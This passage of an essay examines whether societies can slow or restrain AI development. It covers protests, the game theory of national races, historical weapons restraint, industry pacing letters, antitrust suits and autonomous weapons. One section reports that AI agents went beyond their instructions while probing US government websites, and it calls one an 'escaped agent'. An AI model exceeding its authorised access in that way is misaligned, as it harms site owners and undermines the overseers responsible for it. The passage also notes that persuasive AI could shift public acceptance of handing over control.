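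If computing capacity doubles every year, permanently losing a tenth of it sets the AI industry back by about eight weeks, and losing half sets it back by a year. The 25 cancellations Heatmap counted were equal to only about 3% of the roughly 770 planned data centres it was tracking at the time. Campaigners would have a larger effect if they slowed the growth of capacity, for example by making every new site take much longer to approve. Ireland came closer to this than any American state had. From 2021 it largely stopped connecting new data centres to the grid around Dublin because data centres were using so much of the country's electricity, and it did not agree on rules for new connections until December 2025. Companies could still build in other countries in the meantime.

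### Protest and violence

A much smaller number of campaigners oppose the technology itself. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises legal protests and lobbies for an international halt to the most powerful systems. Members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. None of these companies stopped training models as a result.

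A few people have used violence. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, leaving a note that read "No data centers". Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Crowds have also burned Waymo cars, but not always because of AI. The best-known fires, in Los Angeles in June 2025, happened during protests against immigration raids.

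Experiments on other movements suggest that extreme tactics can backfire. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found, across several causes, that people who read about protesters blocking roads or committing vandalism supported the movement less, because they identified less with the protesters. But Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found in 2022 that a radical group could increase support for a moderate group in the same movement by making the moderate group look more reasonable.

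The attacks of April 2026 do not appear to have changed Americans' minds about AI. Pew's poll in February and the AP-NORC poll in September found almost the same share of people worried about its pace. The polls worded their questions slightly differently, so a small shift could have been missed, but a large backlash against AI's critics would probably have shown up.

### Handing over decisions

About eight in ten American adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In November 2026, AI company leaders argued in public about what that should mean. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's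 chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

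Amodei's distinction is sensible, and most passengers already accept it. A Waymo makes life-critical decisions every second, but it doesn't choose the speed limit, and California could take it off the freeway in a day. Governing, however, also consists of tasks, such as deciding who gets a disability payment, whether to close a restaurant, and whether to grant bail. If AI became better and cheaper at each, Friis and Riley's results suggest that the public might agree to hand many of them over one at a time. People could then lose much of their control without being asked whether they wanted AI to govern them.

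The dispute doesn't show which company would give up the least human control. All three leaders sell AI that does work on its own, and each has a reason to look more trustworthy than the others. But none of them publicly argued for letting AI rule, which suggests they expect the idea to be unpopular.

Public reluctance could change, and AI could help change it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

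Neither study tried to make people like AI more, and campaigners against AI can use the same tools. But the companies that make the most persuasive models also have the most to gain if the public becomes more willing to accept AI. Brown and Duguid expected society to restrain technologies by arguing about them, but they didn't have to consider a technology that could take part in those arguments and win them.

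## Whether competition defeats a decision to hold back

Allan Dafoe thinks choice is easy to see over a few decades but much harder to find over centuries, and he attributes this to competition between societies. In his theory, which he calls "military-economic adaptationism", societies that decline a powerful technology lose to those that adopt it, so the survivors end up with much the same technology whatever their people wanted.

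A society that holds back can lose in several ways. A better-armed rival may conquer it or dictate the terms of trade. The society's factories may lose customers, which leaves less tax revenue to pay for an army. Or its leaders may see a rival pulling ahead and copy the technology before anything worse happens. This resembles Hanson's argument about willing uploads, with countries in place of people.

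The theory allows for choice wherever competition is weak. It also applies only to technologies that help their users win. If a weapon were as likely to destroy its owner as the enemy, the countries that declined it might outlast those that adopted it.

### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, expected governments to adopt technology faster when power was spread more evenly between countries, because each government would have more reason to fear a challenge. They tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

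They measured each country's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use, and combined the shares into an index of concentration. The index would be 0 if all countries were equally powerful and 1 if a single country had everything. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the two centuries. The table shows how fast per-person use of a new technology grew at different levels of concentration. The last row follows from the straight-line relationship they estimated.

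| Concentration of world power | Growth in use per year | Time for use to double |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 5.6% | About 12.5 years |
| Average | 4.26% | About 16.5 years |
| One standard deviation above average | About 2.9% | About 24 years |

Shifts in the index helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way around. The effect was about 20% larger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

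Sweden's railways show how the pressure can work. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Members had long known that railways could move troops, but the outbreak of the Crimean War made defence urgent, and one supporter compared railways to fortifications. Parliament soon agreed to large public investments, and by the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building lines.

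These results concern how fast technologies spread, not whether they do. Milner and Solstad studied technologies that many countries came to use, so their data exclude any that failed to spread despite competition. They also found no sign that rivalry affected when people invented the twenty technologies. They had more than 80,000 observations, but the balance of world power shifted only a few times in two centuries, so something else that changed at the same times could explain part of the pattern.

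They also warn that their theory may fit cutting-edge technology less well. When a few countries hold most of the power, they can agree to keep a technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Advanced AI is cutting-edge, and its leading developers are in the United States and China. By this reasoning, having so few leaders could make restraint easier, provided they are willing to restrain themselves too.

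### A game with two countries

A simple game shows why they might not be. In it, two countries each decide whether to race to build a powerful technology or hold back. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one of the countries.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 5 | 1 |

If the other country holds back, racing earns 5 instead of 3. If the other country races, racing earns 1 instead of 0. Each country therefore races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

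Now suppose the technology might escape everyone's control, so that if anyone races, both countries suffer the same expected loss, *L*. A country that races alone now gets 5 − *L*. When *L* is more than 2, that is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so neither country gains by racing alone. But mutual racing remains stable too. If one country races, the other bears the expected loss either way, and it gets 1 − *L* by racing but only −*L* by holding back.

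Each country's choice then depends on how likely it thinks the other is to race. If that chance is *p*, holding back is better when *p* is less than (*L* − 2)/(*L* − 1).

| Expected loss if anyone races | Holding back is better if the chance that the other races is below |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Never better |
| 2.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 12 | 91% |

The countries need less trust when the danger is greater, but they still need some. Inspections help by giving each government a reason to lower its estimate of *p*.

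Both governments also have to believe the danger is large enough. If one thinks the expected loss is 4 and the other thinks it is 1, the second will race, and the first will then do better by racing too. Their estimates could easily differ that much. An expected loss of 2 could be a 15% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of about 13 units, or a 1% chance of one with a loss of 200.

In the game, a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer increased the expected loss by more than 1 unit, for example by leaving both countries less time for safety tests, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

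### Which game AI resembles

People who disagree about racing often disagree about the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses alone then becomes less secure, so everyone races. But the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both countries. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. Its conclusion that everyone races follows if governments do weigh the two dangers that way.

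Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better modeled as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to cooperate if the other does. The game above becomes a trust dilemma when the expected loss exceeds 2.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations:

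- Both countries pause whatever the other does, because the catastrophe would be so costly.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both prefer a joint pause, but each needs to trust the other.
- The leader pauses, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The fourth situation is awkward for anyone who hopes a responsible leader will set an example. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently only limited room for a stable pause. They argue that one is becoming more plausible as people see AI as more dangerous, and they cite polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But a poll of citizens is weak evidence of what a government believes about the danger. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future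 of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Even players who understand the total risk can still end up taking it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each player repeatedly chooses safe or unsafe development, and unsafe choices add to a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe do better on average than two who are always unsafe if that risk can rise above about 13%, but the unsafe choice yields more in each individual round.

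### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began work towards a bomb and stopped.

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons spread because they had no substitute. But for many countries, a US promise of protection was a substitute. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, added inspections, so a government that gave up the bomb had some assurance that its neighbours had done the same.

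Nuclear restraint is strong evidence against the idea that every country able to build a decisive weapon will do so. Germany and Japan have lived without nuclear weapons for eighty years and become rich. But the leading powers that organised this restraint kept their own weapons, and nearly half of the world's people live in the nine nuclear states.

Ukraine is the best example for Dafoe's side. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Russia had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not simply have used the weapons, but other governments may still conclude that giving them up was a mistake. Restraint among the nuclear powers is weakening too. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

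### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which continued after the country signed the 1972 treaty, shows how badly an agreement can fail without inspections. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the work only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

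Mistrust helped to keep the programme going. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped. They were wrong, but with no inspectors they had little way of finding out. The treaty still has no inspectors. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify that countries obey it.

In this case one side held back and the other raced, but the racer gained little. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it already had nuclear ones, which could deter the same enemies more reliably. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. A country can tolerate cheating when the forbidden weapon adds little to what it already has. Cheating would be much more dangerous if the technology gave the cheat a lasting lead.

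### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them on a huge scale. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then chose to return to the sword, partly because guns let a peasant with little skill kill a samurai. The book made Japan a favourite example of a society that gave up a weapon.

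Historians of Japan have objected that the country never gave up guns. In a 2009 article, David Howell showed that officials treated the guns villagers kept much like farm tools. The shoguns licensed guns and limited who could make them, but lords kept guns in their arsenals and samurai went on studying gunnery. Japan did largely stop improving guns for war.

Peace explains Japan's turn away from guns better than a love of swords does. The Tokugawa family defeated its last major rivals in 1615, and after a rebellion in 1637–38 Japan had no large war for more than two centuries. No foreign power seriously threatened it for most of that time. A lord who spent heavily on better guns would have had no enemy to use them against and would have alarmed the shogun.

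The corrected story fits Dafoe's theory better than Perrin's version did. When American warships arrived in 1853 and competition returned, Japan rearmed quickly, and by 1868 armies with imported rifles were fighting a civil war. Because it had fallen behind, Japan had to accept unequal trade treaties, but it caught up in time to defeat Russia in 1905.

But pressure from abroad does not guarantee that a country adapts. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan modernised its state while Qing China, which also faced Western power, failed to. China suffered for falling behind, as Dafoe would expect, but even losing several wars did not make its government adopt what it needed in time.

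### One company stops

In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

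The September pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI says there that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. By mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world.

So a leading company can stop by itself for eleven days without losing its place, but it is much less clear that it could stop for a year. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, since another escaped agent could have brought lawsuits and regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a broader warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

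### Asking to slow down together

Many people inside AI companies say their employers can't slow down for long unless rivals do too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a later total of 1,386. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders from OpenAI and Google. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Clark, *Import AI 467*).

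As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the statement calls for mechanisms that people could use later. It doesn't call on anyone to slow down now, so a company can endorse it without giving anything up.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would prefer to race even if the others stopped, so a joint promise would not hold without penalties. But if the signatories mean what they say, many of them think they are in the trust game, where reliable information about rivals might be enough for them to hold back. In September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework themselves and let third parties verify it.

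American competition law makes such negotiations risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), they allege that the companies' leaders in effect agreed to slow down by publicly supporting the idea. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

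The suit makes some sense because companies that fix prices also agree to hold back, and antitrust law is meant to stop such agreements. A court would have to distinguish a slowdown that protects the public from one that protects profits, and the same slowdown might do both. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

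The companies also face a lawsuit for not slowing down. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

### A national ban

A law that bound every American company could keep competition among them from defeating a decision to hold back. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the wording covers systems that already exist.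 The bill has not become law. Casar now calls a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

No American law can bind laboratories in China, and President Trump has made that the main argument against slowing down. In late September he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reports that he later ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was leading China and meant to stay ahead. In terms of the game, he thinks the prize is large and the expected loss is small, and a country with both beliefs will race. The agreement with Xi could still matter, since shared evidence of danger might lead both governments to expect a larger loss.

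### How long an agreement could last

A leader that stops may have more time than Trump's argument suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so when the leader halts, the follower slows down too and needs 12 months to catch up.

That margin shrinks during a joint pause. Both countries keep adding computers, which Gan assumes double in power every six months, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frontier where development stopped. After two years, the follower would need less than six months. The other side would have less time to respond, so it would have to monitor more closely. Eventually, the burden of monitoring closely enough to deter cheating would outweigh what a country gained from the agreement.

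| Assumption | How long an agreement could hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause from 2035, which is longer than any of these. The exact figures depend on made-up values, so they are not forecasts. The reason the time runs out is more useful because it suggests a remedy. If the two countries also limited the number of new chips, the follower's catch-up time would shrink more slowly.

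American chip controls affect the same margin. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 companies have needed a licence to use advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to get around earlier limits. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls.

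These controls slow a rival without requiring the United States to slow down, but they could make an agreement easier to keep. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The controls could also make an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese leaders may see them as proof that the United States intends to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and Beijing could reasonably treat the controls as part of a race.

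### Autonomous weapons

Governments have made some slow progress toward regulating weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

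The armed forces are preparing before the text is settled. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for its drones to begin work by October 2027. A country in the talks can sincerely want limits and still prepare for a world without them.

Limits on autonomous weapons will be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons were. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but a drone that waits for a person's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't. After an inspection, a software update could remove the need for permission overnight.
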